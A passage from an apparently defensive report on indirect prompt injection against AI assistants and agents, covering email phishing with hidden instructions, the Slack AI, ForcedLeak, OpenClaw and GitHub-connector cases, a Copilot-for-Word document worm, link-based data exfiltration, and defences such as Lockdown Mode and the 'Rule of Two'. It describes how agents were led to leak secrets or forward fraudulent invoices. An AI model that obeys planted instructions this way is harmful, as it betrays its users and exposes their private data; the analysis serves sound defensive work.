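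Anyone who has a person's phone number can normally message them on WhatsApp. A stranger has a harder time on Slack, where the sender must already share a workspace or conversation with the victim or persuade them to accept an invitation. An assistant that reads the phone's notifications can see messages from both without accessing either app directly, and may receive them in one list. The user might reasonably trust a Slack message from a colleague more than a WhatsApp message from an unknown number, but the assistant can easily miss that difference when both arrive as "notifications".

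| Source | What a stranger can write by default | Question that brings it up |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A message of almost any length | One on a similar topic, or a request for recent mail |
| Calendar invitation | A title and description, if the account accepts unknown senders | One about the user's schedule |
| WhatsApp notification | The first lines of a message | One about new messages |
| Slack notification | Usually nothing without shared access | One about new messages |

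### What attackers have sent

Researchers staged the attacks in these demonstrations and could see what the assistant did. Reports of genuine attacks in real mail come from companies that sell mail filters. Those companies can see what arrives, but not what an assistant does with it afterwards.

For most of 2026, the planted text that these companies found was meant for the filters themselves. Scholten and Filar (2026) work at Sublime Security, which makes email security software. In June, they wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection the company had been seeing in the wild was an attempt to get AI security tools to judge a message harmless. In one example, a phishing email contained hidden text copied from an unrelated newsletter that had previously got past spam filters. Sublime Security counts this as prompt injection,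 although the newsletter text contains no instructions. It only makes the message look more ordinary to a classifier, so it is more like the fake supplement anecdotes on Reddit than EchoLeak.

Microsoft (2026) had a similar experience when its analysts searched email for invisible characters that can carry hidden instructions to a model. The first version of the search also caught the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After the analysts tuned it, hits rose sharply on 9 February, but these were finance-themed phishing messages that used the characters to get past filters. Counting emails with hidden characters would therefore overstate how many are aimed at assistants, perhaps by a lot.

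In October, two reports described messages that did target assistants. The email security company Barracuda published the first on 7 October, and *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it. The message looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment that led to stolen credentials or malware if the reader opened it, and hidden text that could make an assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent.

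This isn't zero-click, because the victim still has to open something. The assistant can make the message more credible, since a user who has learned to distrust urgent emails may be less suspicious of an assistant's list of the day's priorities. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text that told the assistant to add a false action item about changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case of an assistant following the instructions.

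The second report came from Sublime Security on 26 October, about an invoice fraud it had observed four days earlier. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the emails went mostly to financial controllers. They contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the target company and added an invented chain of earlier replies.

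The same email contained invisible instructions for any agent reading it to forward the message and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target company. The attacker apparently hoped that someone there, or another agent, would process the invoice. This request is more modest than EchoLeak's and might be harder to catch. A rule against agents sending data to outsiders wouldn't block it, because the destination was inside the company. The forwarded invoice would also come from the financial controller's mailbox, so the accounts team would have more reason to trust it than the original.

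Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't mention any model, or any agent at a target company, forwarding the email. It isn't clear whether the tested models had a tool for forwarding mail, which they would have needed to complete the attack.

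The public reports contain no confirmed case in which an assistant obeyed an attacker's email outside a test. This is somewhat reassuring, since researchers and journalists would be keen to report one. But a successful attack might leave little evidence. The user can't see the instructions, a skewed summary looks normal, and a forwarded invoice looks like something the controller did. Security companies can also miss attacks they don't know how to look for, and EchoLeak's instructions looked like ordinary business text. The attempts so far seem to be early experiments, and the number of assistants with permission to act on mail is probably a better guide to future attacks than the number of hidden instructions seen so far.

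### How providers have replied

Microsoft responded to both sets of Copilot findings with fixes on its own servers. According to Reddy and Gujral, after EchoLeak it also began removing certain links and embedded images from outside mail before Copilot reads it, and reportedly added an option to limit Copilot's use of outside communications. That option makes Copilot less useful, because some of the answers people want are in mail from customers.

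In June 2025, Google described its layers of protection for Gemini. Classifiers look for planted instructions in mail and files, and extra text around the content reminds the model to stick to the user's task. Software strips suspicious links and outside images from the answer. Gemini asks for confirmation before risky actions such as deleting a calendar event, and tells the user when it has blocked something. Google has also trained its models against examples of such attacks.

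How much each of these layers helps depends on the attack. A confirmation request would probably have stopped several of the calendar attacks, since a user who has just asked about Thursday's meetings would be surprised by a question about opening the shutters. It would not have helped against EchoLeak, because users aren't asked to approve loading an image. The defence against EchoLeak has to be in the software that displays the answer and cover every service that software calls.

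Reddy and Gujral recommend that developers also wrap outside mail in tags that mark it as untrusted, and tell the model not to follow instructions inside those tags. This may not work, because Ye and colleagues found in experiments that a passage's style could outweigh its label. A stricter approach is for the software to limit its own actions based on a record of where the text came from. For example, it could refuse to load images or create links whenever the context contains outside text. That rule would hold even if the model were fooled, but it would also apply to many harmless conversations, since most inboxes are full of outside mail.

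### What a verified sender proves

Email has its own three-part system for checking senders. SPF lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publish a list of servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature, which shows that the signing domain handled the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" address matches one that passed either test, and lets the domain's owner ask other mail servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

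PowerDMARC, which sells DMARC services, argues that strict DMARC enforcement is required before an AI system processes a message, because email is the main way attackers deliver planted text. Enforcement does stop one trick, in which a stranger forges a colleague's address to get any extra weight the assistant gives to colleagues. Any plan to restrict an assistant to known senders also depends on the addresses being genuine.

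Passing the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks shows only that an email really came from the domain it claims. An attacker can register a new domain, set up all three correctly, and send planted instructions that pass. Using a free Gmail account is even easier, because the mail really does come from Google. EchoLeak did not require a particular sender address, so its email could have passed too.

The October messages show the limits of DMARC in practice. The invoice fraud put executives' names in the display name, which is free text that DMARC doesn't check. If the address belonged to a domain the attacker controlled, the message could pass with a chief executive's name at the top. In Barracuda's sample, the sender and recipient addresses were the same. If the attacker had forged the address, a strict DMARC policy could have blocked the email, but if the attacker had broken into the mailbox, the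 email would have passed as genuine. A compromised mailbox is worse for an assistant, because the planted text would come from a real, verified account that the recipient's organisation may have been corresponding with for years.

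## How do workplace channels, shared documents and tickets carry planted instructions?

A stranger can email almost anyone at a company but needs an account to post in its chat workspace. That keeps most attackers out. But a workplace assistant can search channels its user has never opened, and employees and software often copy outsiders' text into the company's systems.

### Who can post, and whose assistant can search

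Slack offers these kinds of conversation, and other workplace chat services have similar ones:

| Conversation | Who can post | Whose assistant can search it |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel | Any member, and guests someone has added | Any member's |
| Private channel | Members and guests someone has added | Those of members in the channel |
| Direct message, alone or in a small group | The people in it | Those of members in the conversation |
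| Channel shared with other companies | Invited people from up to 250 companies | Those of members with access, at each company |

Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* explains what third-party AI apps can search. They can search all public channels, but the user can refuse the separate permissions they need for private channels and direct messages. If the user grants those permissions, a single question can put a colleague's public-channel post and the user's private messages in the same context window.

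The search is narrower when other people will see the answer. An app called from a public channel gets results only from public channels, and one called from a channel shared with another company gets results only from that channel. These limits stop the app from showing private text to the wrong people, but an employee's own searches also cover shared channels, so they can still return a partner company's messages.

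Guests in Slack, such as contractors, can't use AI apps, but they can still write text that a member's assistant will read.

Bots can post too, if they have permission. A bot that announces new support tickets posts customers' words under its own name. As when the recruiter uploads an applicant's CV, an agent can't tell from the name on the message who wrote it.

### The Slack AI attack of August 2024

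PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on Slack AI, which at the time answered questions using a workspace's messages. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI products its clients buy, so it benefits from publicity about flaws in such products.

In the demonstration, the victim had saved an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who had an ordinary account in the same workspace, created a public channel that nobody else joined and posted one message there. The message contained the name of the service the key was for, so a search for the key was likely to return the message. It also contained instructions for the assistant to answer with a fake error message and a link for logging in again. The attacker didn't know the key, so the link had a placeholder for the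 assistant to replace with the key.

When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search retrieved the victim's own note and the attacker's message. Slack AI replied with the fake error and a link to the attacker's server that contained the key in its web address. If the victim clicked the link, the server's log would record the key. The attack therefore required a click, and a careful user might have been suspicious of a login request from a search assistant.

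Slack's permission checks worked correctly. The victim was allowed to read the private channel, and every member was allowed to read the public one. The attacker needed an account only to post the message, because Slack AI read the secret using the victim's permissions. The attacker had to guess roughly what someone would ask about, but the demonstration search also returned messages about other keys, which PromptArmor took as a sign that an attacker might not need to name a particular secret.

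Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but here it cited only the victim's private channel, which would have misled anyone who checked the citation. The attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, planted text made Slack AI show a phishing link when the user asked for a summary of a manager's messages, but this time the citation led to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations varied largely by chance, though two examples are too few to show how often they failed.

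PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the information in the first video was in a public channel, which all members can search, and called this "intended behavior." Slack described its search correctly, but the secret came from a private channel, and Slack didn't address why a public message could change what the assistant did with that secret. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as evidence that Slack didn't yet understand the problem.

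PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the risk as phishing by someone with an existing account, "under very limited and specific circumstances", and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack didn't explain in the statement what the patch changed.

Slack AI also began to search uploaded files on 14 August, after PromptArmor finished its tests. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an attacker no longer needed an account, since an employee might download a PDF with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that a representative of Salesforce, Slack's owner, didn't answer a question about this.

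### Slack's assistant in 2026

Slack's current assistant, Slackbot, can use all public information in the workspace and any private information its user can see. Depending on the company's settings, it can also search the web and connected services. So a colleague's public post can reach an assistant that has access to private messages, as it could in 2024.

Slack has added protections around that search, which it says include arranging the model's context to reduce the risk of prompt injection, filtering web addresses to prevent phishing, and checking the format of answers. A good address filter would have blocked the link in PromptArmor's demonstration. Slack doesn't say how many attacks these measures stop.

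Slack has also limited what Slackbot can do through connectors, which link an agent to a user's accounts in other services. Connectors are off until an administrator approves them, and Slackbot can only read through them in the first release. Slack says that once Slackbot can write or delete through them, the user will have to confirm each action. Slackbot already asks before it edits a shared canvas, Slack's type of document. These confirmations could stop Slackbot from acting on a planted instruction, but it can still read one without asking.

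Slack also argues that connectors don't create a new security surface, because they use companies' existing permissions and controls. That argument is weak because in the 2024 attack, the attacker could have obtained the secret even though the permissions worked.

Other companies' assistants, including Claude, Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor, can also connect to Slack. Through Slack's official connection, they can read a channel's full message history and send messages to any type of conversation. An assistant that followed a planted instruction could therefore post another such instruction under its user's name.

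An agent's messages can also leak data without anyone clicking a link, because chat software often visits linked addresses to show previews. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) describes a flaw in a now-deprecated Slack connector from Anthropic. An attacker could manipulate an agent into posting a link with private data in the address, and Slack's preview software would then send the data to the attacker's server. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that PromptArmor has demonstrated a similar attack in several chat apps, including Slack, Microsoft Teams and Discord.

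### ForcedLeak: a web form that fed a sales database

Companies also invite text from people without accounts. A sales team might put an enquiry form on its website, and a support team might accept tickets from anyone with a complaint. Software saves these submissions in internal databases, where staff and their AI assistants read them alongside colleagues' notes.

In 2025, Noma Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. The attack, which Noma named ForcedLeak, went through a Web-to-Lead form. Companies use Web-to-Lead to create forms for outsiders, such as conference attendees, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Each submission becomes a "lead", the record of a possible customer.

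Noma's researchers put their instructions in the form's Description field. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the field holds about 42,000 characters. The text stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce about the new lead.

According to Salesforce Ben, a site that covers Salesforce products, Agentforce carried out the employee's request and the planted instructions together. It searched the database for sensitive information about leads and put what it found into the web address of an image. The request for that image sent the data to a server that Noma had set up to record it.

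EchoLeak also used an image to get data out, but its email entered the context window only if it matched a user's question. ForcedLeak's instructions got in more easily, because sales staff are supposed to look at new leads. Instructions in a support ticket also get in easily, because an assistant that drafts replies has to read the ticket.

Salesforce restricted where content could load from, but the researchers got around this using an expired domain. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce fixed it by enforcing a list of trusted addresses and securing the expired domain again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Strangers could still write to the database after the fix because companies still needed their forms.

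In April 2026, another security company, Capsule Security, published PipeLeak, a second attack on Agentforce through a public lead form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that PipeLeak sent the data by email. A list of trusted web addresses doesn't restrict email. Capsule also found ShareLeak, which used a form in Microsoft's SharePoint to make a Copilot agent email customer data to an attacker.

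Security Boulevard reports that both companies patched these flaws. Claw Times, a small site that relies partly on reporting by VentureBeat, says that Microsoft's January patch didn't fully prevent data theft. It also reports that Salesforce fixed "the specific scenario described" and now requires a person to confirm agents' email actions by default. That could block other email attacks if the person reads the message before approving it.

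### Channel descriptions and error logs in OpenClaw

Agents read some text that few people think of as messages. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that the unauthorised version of Cline installed, runs on people's own devices and can connect to chat apps. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, studied 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Four describe how ordinary data, such as file paths and Slack channel details, could carry instructions into the context window. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the designers treated these routes as sources of information and didn't consider that someone might write a command there.

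OpenClaw could put a Slack channel's topic and description into the system prompt, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* (2026). An instruction planted there could have the same authority as the rest of the system prompt. An attacker would have needed permission to edit the channel's details, which most strangers would lack. If the agent could use tools, the planted instruction could cause unwanted actions or leak data, according to GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026). Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw.

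OpenClaw also had trouble checking who sent a message. Its users can list the people whose messages the agent should accept, but 13 advisories describe checks that relied on names senders could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, any user could set their display name to "alice" and pass as an approved user whose account ID was "alice". The fix was to compare only permanent IDs. In shared Slack workspaces, a separate flaw meant OpenClaw could accept some interactions, such as button clicks, before fully checking the sender, so an unauthorised member could add text to an active session (GitLab, *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr*, 2026).

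Outsiders could also write to OpenClaw's error logs. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) explains how the company's researchers noticed this while their own copy of the agent was helping them fix its settings. The agent was reading its logs, which contained text from programs that had tried to connect. These programs send headers that describe themselves, and OpenClaw logged two of the headers if the connection closed early. An attacker could leave nearly 15,000 characters this way without a password. The agent would read this text if its user later asked for help with an error.

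This attack required network access to OpenClaw. The researchers' search suggested that more than 10,000 copies were reachable from the internet, but it did not measure how many users had the agent read its logs. In the test, the planted text reached the agent, which recognised it as a likely attack, warned the user and did not act on it. Eye Security still considered the flaw worth fixing because a more patient attacker might write something more convincing. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed it in version 2026.2.13.

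### A Word document that passes its instructions on

In all these cases, the attacker or an employee has to put the text into each source. An assistant that writes documents can do some of this for the attacker. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, July 2026) showed how Microsoft's Copilot for Word could copy planted instructions from one document into another.

In his example, an attacker compromises a trusted website and hides instructions in a market analysis. An employee downloads the analysis and gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Copilot follows the hidden instructions, changes some of the company's figures and copies the instructions into the new report. The employee shares the report, and the same thing happens when a colleague uses it as source material for another one. Deleting the original download wouldn't help, because each new report contains its own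 copy of the instructions.

The instructions are in small white text that most readers won't see. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to the model, so the model can't tell that the text was hidden.

Copying the text into a new report also makes it look more trustworthy, because the report has a colleague's name on it. A rule that lets an assistant rely only on internal documents would block the download but allow the report.

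How far the instructions spread depends on how often people reuse the affected documents. If colleagues give a document to Copilot *n* times on average, and Copilot copies the instructions in a share *c* of those cases, then:

new affected documents per affected document = *n* × *c*

Spread tends to grow if the result is above 1 and die out if it is below. Suppose the copying rate *c* is 25%, an invented figure. A project report reused twice would then produce half a new affected document on average, while a template reused 20 times would produce five. Templates and standard reports would therefore be the most important files to check. Måløy doesn't report a copying rate, so we can't tell from his demonstration whether a real outbreak would last.

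Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. On 3 April, Microsoft introduced a new editing mode that blocked his original wording, but by 9 April he had made the attack work again with a different task. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy repeated the attack with GPT-5.6, the latest model available. He published on 28 July without revealing the exact text of the attack, arguing that companies couldn't protect themselves from a problem they didn't know about.

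The attack is more limited than Måløy's term "worm" might suggest. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* reports that opening or sharing an affected document wasn't enough to trigger it. Someone has to give the document to Copilot as material for a new task. Gridinsoft also notes that Måløy's report contains no evidence of attacks on real organisations. Måløy advises users to review outside documents before giving them to Copilot, and to check Copilot's output before anyone else reuses it. But users could easily miss small white text when looking over a page, so they would also have to search for hidden text and compare the figures with the originals.

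### Couldn't an employee do the harm anyway?

Slack emphasised in 2024 that the attacker in PromptArmor's demonstration needed an account in the same workspace. This is a reasonable defence, because an employee who wants to harm the company can already copy files, leak messages or send colleagues a phishing link. Companies deal with that risk through hiring, contracts and audit logs, and an attack that only insiders can carry out might not add much to it. The attacker also had to post the instructions from a named account.

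Planting an instruction gives an insider indirect use of a colleague's access, including to files the insider's own account can't open. A junior employee who can't read the finance director's private messages could plant text for the director's AI assistant to find. PromptArmor acknowledges that insiders already leak data from Slack, but argues that the attack greatly increases the risk because the attacker no longer needs access to a private channel to steal data from it.

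Injection also makes deception easier. Someone who receives a phishing message directly from a colleague may wonder why that colleague wants them to log in again. In the Slack AI attack, the link came from the company's own assistant, in answer to the victim's question, with a citation to the victim's own channel. The attacker didn't need to contact the victim or know when they would ask.

How strong the objection is therefore depends on how a company divides access to its data. In a firm of ten people who can all read the same files, an insider gains little from injection except a better way to hide their involvement. In a hospital or bank, where most employees can see only a small part of the records, an insider could gain a lot.

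The objection also assumes that only employees use the accounts, but guests, partner companies' staff and people with stolen passwords can use them too. It doesn't apply to ForcedLeak, where anyone who could fill in the form could plant the instructions.

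## How does exposure depend on what the agent may fetch?

The deployer decides what the agent may read. Each new fetch permission makes the agent more useful but also lets more people, including attackers, put text in front of the model. The table lists these permissions roughly from narrowest to widest.

| What the agent may fetch | Who gains a path to the model | What the user loses without it |
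|---|---|---|
| Text the user supplies | Anyone whose words the user pastes or uploads | Help with any document at all |
| An approved list of sites | The sites' operators, and anyone they allow to post | Current facts from known sources, such as product manuals |
| Addresses already seen in the conversation | Anyone whose link the user pastes, and often anyone whose page turns up in a search | Following up a link in a message or article |
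| A search index or cached copies | Anyone with text on an indexed page | Answers from pages the user doesn't know about |
| The live web | The same people, plus operators who show agents a different page | Today's prices, stock and news |
| A browser where the user is logged in | People who can write on pages that only the user sees, such as sellers who send messages | Bookings, orders and forms |
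| Connectors to private accounts | Correspondents, colleagues, guests, and strangers with the user's address | Answers from the user's own mail, chats and files |
| New messages, read without a request | The same people, who can now also choose when the agent runs | Sorting and answering mail while the user is away |

The levels don't always contain one another. For example, a company can connect an agent to its mail without giving it web access. Some levels also expand what the agent can do more than they expand the set of people who can write text it reads. Any agent that browsed Reddit could have read the comment that hijacked Comet, but Comet could also open the user's Gmail.

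Caching gives only limited protection, because a cached copy includes any planted text that was on the page when the crawler visited. It does stop an operator from sending special text to an agent mid-task, as Alibaba Cloud's servers did, and it gives moderators some time to delete a new comment.

Letting an agent read unattended doesn't increase the number of people who can plant instructions, but it makes fetching, the second step of the chain, almost certain. EchoLeak's email was fetched only when someone asked a question on a matching topic. An agent that processes every new message will read a planted one within minutes, as Cline's issue-sorting agent would have done, and the user isn't there to notice anything odd.

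### Anthropic's limits on web fetching

Developers who build on Claude, Anthropic's model, can add a tool that retrieves a page from its web address. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can use it to open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, the result of a tool that the developer runs, or an earlier search or fetch. Claude therefore can't open an address it has composed itself, which blocks the common trick in which planted text tells a model to put private data into a web address and then visit it. In June 2026, Anthropic's page still warned developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

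Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a Chinese edition from November 2026, keeps the rule and describes more controls. Developers can switch off any of the three sources of addresses and cap the number of fetches, which has no limit by default. The tool also refuses an address that seems to contain a password or API key, unless the key appears in the user's message or the developer's system prompt.

The rule has gaps because it accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools, even when those results repeat an address Claude wrote, as an error message might. Willison (2025) noted that it also accepts addresses from user messages, where applications often insert text from elsewhere.

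Willison (2026) describes a working attack that exploited another gap. Ayush Paul got around a similar rule in Claude's chat app, which at the time let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose links let Claude spell out the user's details one letter at a time. Every address Claude visited was already on the page, so it never composed one, but Paul could read the user's name, home city and employer from the order of the visits to his server.

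We can calculate how much such a site can learn. If every page offers *k* links and the agent makes *m* fetches, the visits can reveal at most:

*m* × log₂ *k* bits

With 26 links on each page, each fetch reveals up to 4.7 bits, or one letter, so leaking an eight-letter name takes eight fetches. A cap of five fetches would have leaked at most five letters. Capping fetches improves security as well as saving money, and Anthropic recommends it to developers concerned about leaks.

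Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally. It has since stopped the chat app from following links on fetched pages. According to the November documentation, the developers' tool still accepts such links by default, so anyone who builds an agent with it has to change that setting to block them.

### An approved site with a comment section

Willison considers a list of approved domains a much stronger control. Such a list also reduces exposure, whereas the address rule mostly limits what data can leave. But a deployer who approves a domain is trusting whoever runs the site, and many operators let strangers post there. An agent that may read a software company's site can fetch the customer forum as well as the manual. If the deployer approves GitHub so that the agent can read documentation there, the agent can also read issues, which almost anyone can open.

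Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that the search tool can restrict results to part of a site, such as its blog, but the fetch tool's filter checks only the domain, so an entry that includes a path never matches. A developer who blocks "example.com/forum" therefore hasn't stopped the fetch tool from opening that forum.

A forum with its own subdomain is easier to exclude. Approving "docs.example.com" leaves out "community.example.com", but approving "example.com" includes both. The developer can't approve "example.com" and also block the forum, because a single request can't contain both an allow list and a block list.

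None of this helps when readers' comments are at the bottom of the manual page itself. The deployer would then need software that extracts the manual and discards the comments before the model sees the page. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code to filter a page first, but this is meant to save tokens, and Claude decides what is relevant. A deployer could also limit the agent to sites that don't accept public posts. This may affect some tasks only modestly, since blocking eight large platforms made one research agent's reports only slightly worse, but it matters more when people want other customers' experiences.

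### OpenAI's link check and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why the company decided a list of trusted sites wasn't enough. Many reputable sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so an attacker can start a link on a trusted domain and end it somewhere else. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

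OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index built by its own crawler, which has no access to users' conversations. If the crawler has already seen the address on the public web, the address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, and the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it.

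Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by an outside security researcher, dates the first version of this check to about August 2025. It says attacks have since become more complex but the problem isn't solved. In December 2026, OpenAI's help pages still listed protection against leaks through web addresses, but without details.

This check barely reduces exposure. A page with a planted review is public, so the crawler has probably seen it, and the agent is allowed to open it. OpenAI acknowledges that the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

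Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, goes further in the same direction. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). As of early December, the setting limits browsing to cached pages and disables deep research and agent mode, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files or retrieving images from the web. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through them when these conflict with its protections.

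Even in Lockdown Mode, OpenAI says, an instruction in a cached page or an uploaded file, for example, could make an answer wrong. The setting is meant to stop stolen data from leaving, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will. Turning it on in ChatGPT has no effect on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can also turn it off for a single chat, and they will be tempted to whenever a page is out of date.

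### What administrators can filter

In an organisation, an administrator usually decides which connectors an agent may use. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, current in December 2026, the administrator can allow an app only for certain roles, and can let it read but not write. A separate setting determines whether ChatGPT asks the user before every action, only before changes, or only before riskier actions. New apps are generally off by default on the Enterprise and Edu plans but on for the Business plan, so a small company may have more connectors than it realises.

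Administrators on some plans can also restrict which content an app retrieves. They can block whole shared drives in Google Drive, particular sites in SharePoint, and particular teams in Microsoft Teams, although the Teams rule doesn't cover one-to-one chats. In Outlook, they can exclude messages with chosen sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential".

These filters sort content mostly by where it is and how secret it is. The Outlook filter could hide a confidential memo from the agent, leaving less for an attacker to steal. But a stranger's email normally arrives without the company's label, so the filter would let it through. The controls that OpenAI lists don't include a filter by sender. That filter would reduce exposure the most, because it would restrict who can write to the agent and not only what the agent can give away.

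In its advice on Lockdown Mode, OpenAI tells administrators to avoid write actions whose results an attacker might see, even in apps they trust. By that standard, adding a note to a private file is safer than posting to a channel shared with another company. OpenAI also warns that a read-only app is less likely to leak data directly but can still supply data that an attacker steals by another route.

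Programmers' tools often have more open defaults. Anyone running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can by default connect it to any MCP server, a program that gives agents tools or data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Administrators can restrict Claude Code to approved servers or turn MCP off, but Anthropic doesn't check the servers' security.

### An invented inbox

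Suppose an agent reads all of a user's new mail, about 50 messages a day. One message in 5,000 contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows 1% of those. All of these numbers are invented. The expected number of successful attacks per user per day is:

50 × 1/5,000 × 1/100 = 0.0001

One user would have about a 3.6% chance of a successful attack over a year, and a service with 10,000 users would have one a day on average.

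If the deployer lets the agent read mail only from known senders, and this removes nine in ten planted messages, the service can expect one successful attack every ten days. Training the model to follow only 0.1% of planted instructions, instead of 1%, would have the same effect, and the two measures together would reduce the rate to one successful attack every 100 days. The drawback of the known-sender rule is that the agent also ignores job applications and first enquiries, which may be the messages that matter most to a sales team.

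These averages describe attackers who send the same text to everyone. An attacker who wants a particular finance director's files can buy access to the same assistant, test different wordings on their own account, and send only one that works. If that wording succeeds half the time and they send it five times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, assuming the attempts are independent. The average of one in 10,000 per day is therefore a poor estimate of the director's risk.

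The known-sender rule may not help the director either, because a determined attacker can first break into a supplier's mailbox or become a known sender. The rule removes nine in ten planted messages in the example, where most planted messages would come from attackers who make little effort.

Successful attacks can also come in clusters, which an average doesn't show. Many users share the same model, so a wording that works against one user's agent will probably work against many others. A service could go months without a successful attack and then have thousands in an afternoon. The long-run average might still be one a day, but a security team that planned for one incident a day would be overwhelmed.

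### The lethal trifecta

If an agent reads both public and private sources, an attacker can plant instructions in the public ones to steal data from the private ones. Within one Slack workspace, a post in a public channel led Slack AI to disclose a secret from a private channel. In June 2025, Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information to the outside world.

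A stranger needs all three to steal data this way, so removing any one stops the theft. They often occur together without anyone intending it. For example, Claude's chat app remembers details from past conversations, which are private data, and its web tool can read a hostile page and send data out through the addresses it visits.

A case from May 2025 shows how one connector can supply all three. The security company Invariant Labs tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus that was connected to a user's GitHub account. The connector could access the user's public and private repositories. The researchers, playing the attacker, put their instructions in an issue on the public repository.

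The user then asked the agent to look at the public repository's open issues, an ordinary request for someone who maintains software. The agent read the planted issue and accessed the private repositories as instructed. It then published what it found in a pull request (a proposal to change code) on the public repository. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad. As with Comet, the attacker could collect the data from the site where they had planted the instruction.

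As with Slack AI, the permissions worked correctly, so GitHub couldn't have fixed the problem by correcting a bug in its connector. Invariant recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. That keeps private data out of any session that reads public issues, but it also prevents a programmer from asking the agent to compare a public bug report with private code.

### Meta's Rule of Two, and what it forbids

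Meta proposed a similar rule in October 2025, which it calls the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

Meta says that if a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't work on its own, and a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as leaks. An agent that deletes a user's files on a stranger's orders breaks Meta's rule if it had all three properties, even though it hasn't sent anything out.

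An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. A planted review could lead a shopping agent with no private data to put the wrong blender in the basket. An agent that has private data but no way to send anything could still give its user a false summary. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode leaves users in roughly this second position, because planted text can still reach the model but there are fewer ways to get data out.

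Planted text can also pass from one session to another. A deployer might have one session summarize public issues, then give the summary to a second session that can read private code. If planted text survives in the summary, it enters the second session as if it were internal material. The instructions in the Word documents spread to new reports in much the same way.

The main objection to such rules is that they forbid the most useful agents. An assistant that handles a company's customer mail needs all three properties for nearly every message, because it has to read messages from strangers, look up orders in a private database, and reply. *Trident* (2026), a design for a secure agent published in November, argues that agents are most useful when what they read determines what they do next, for example when a user asks one to do whatever a caterer's email requests. Attackers also rely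 on the agent acting on what it reads.

Meta's rule permits these agents if a person supervises them. But having to approve 50 replies a day reduces the time the agent saves, and the person will probably stop reading the requests carefully. The rule is also too coarse to distinguish an agent that can reply only to the original sender from one that can email anybody, although a stranger can do much less with the first. For a deployer who can't build anything more precise, it's a good default, because it is easy to check and doesn't depend on how well a model resists attacks. For customer mail, it makes companies choose between saving a person's time and keeping the agent useful, and many will choose usefulness.

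### Planning before reading

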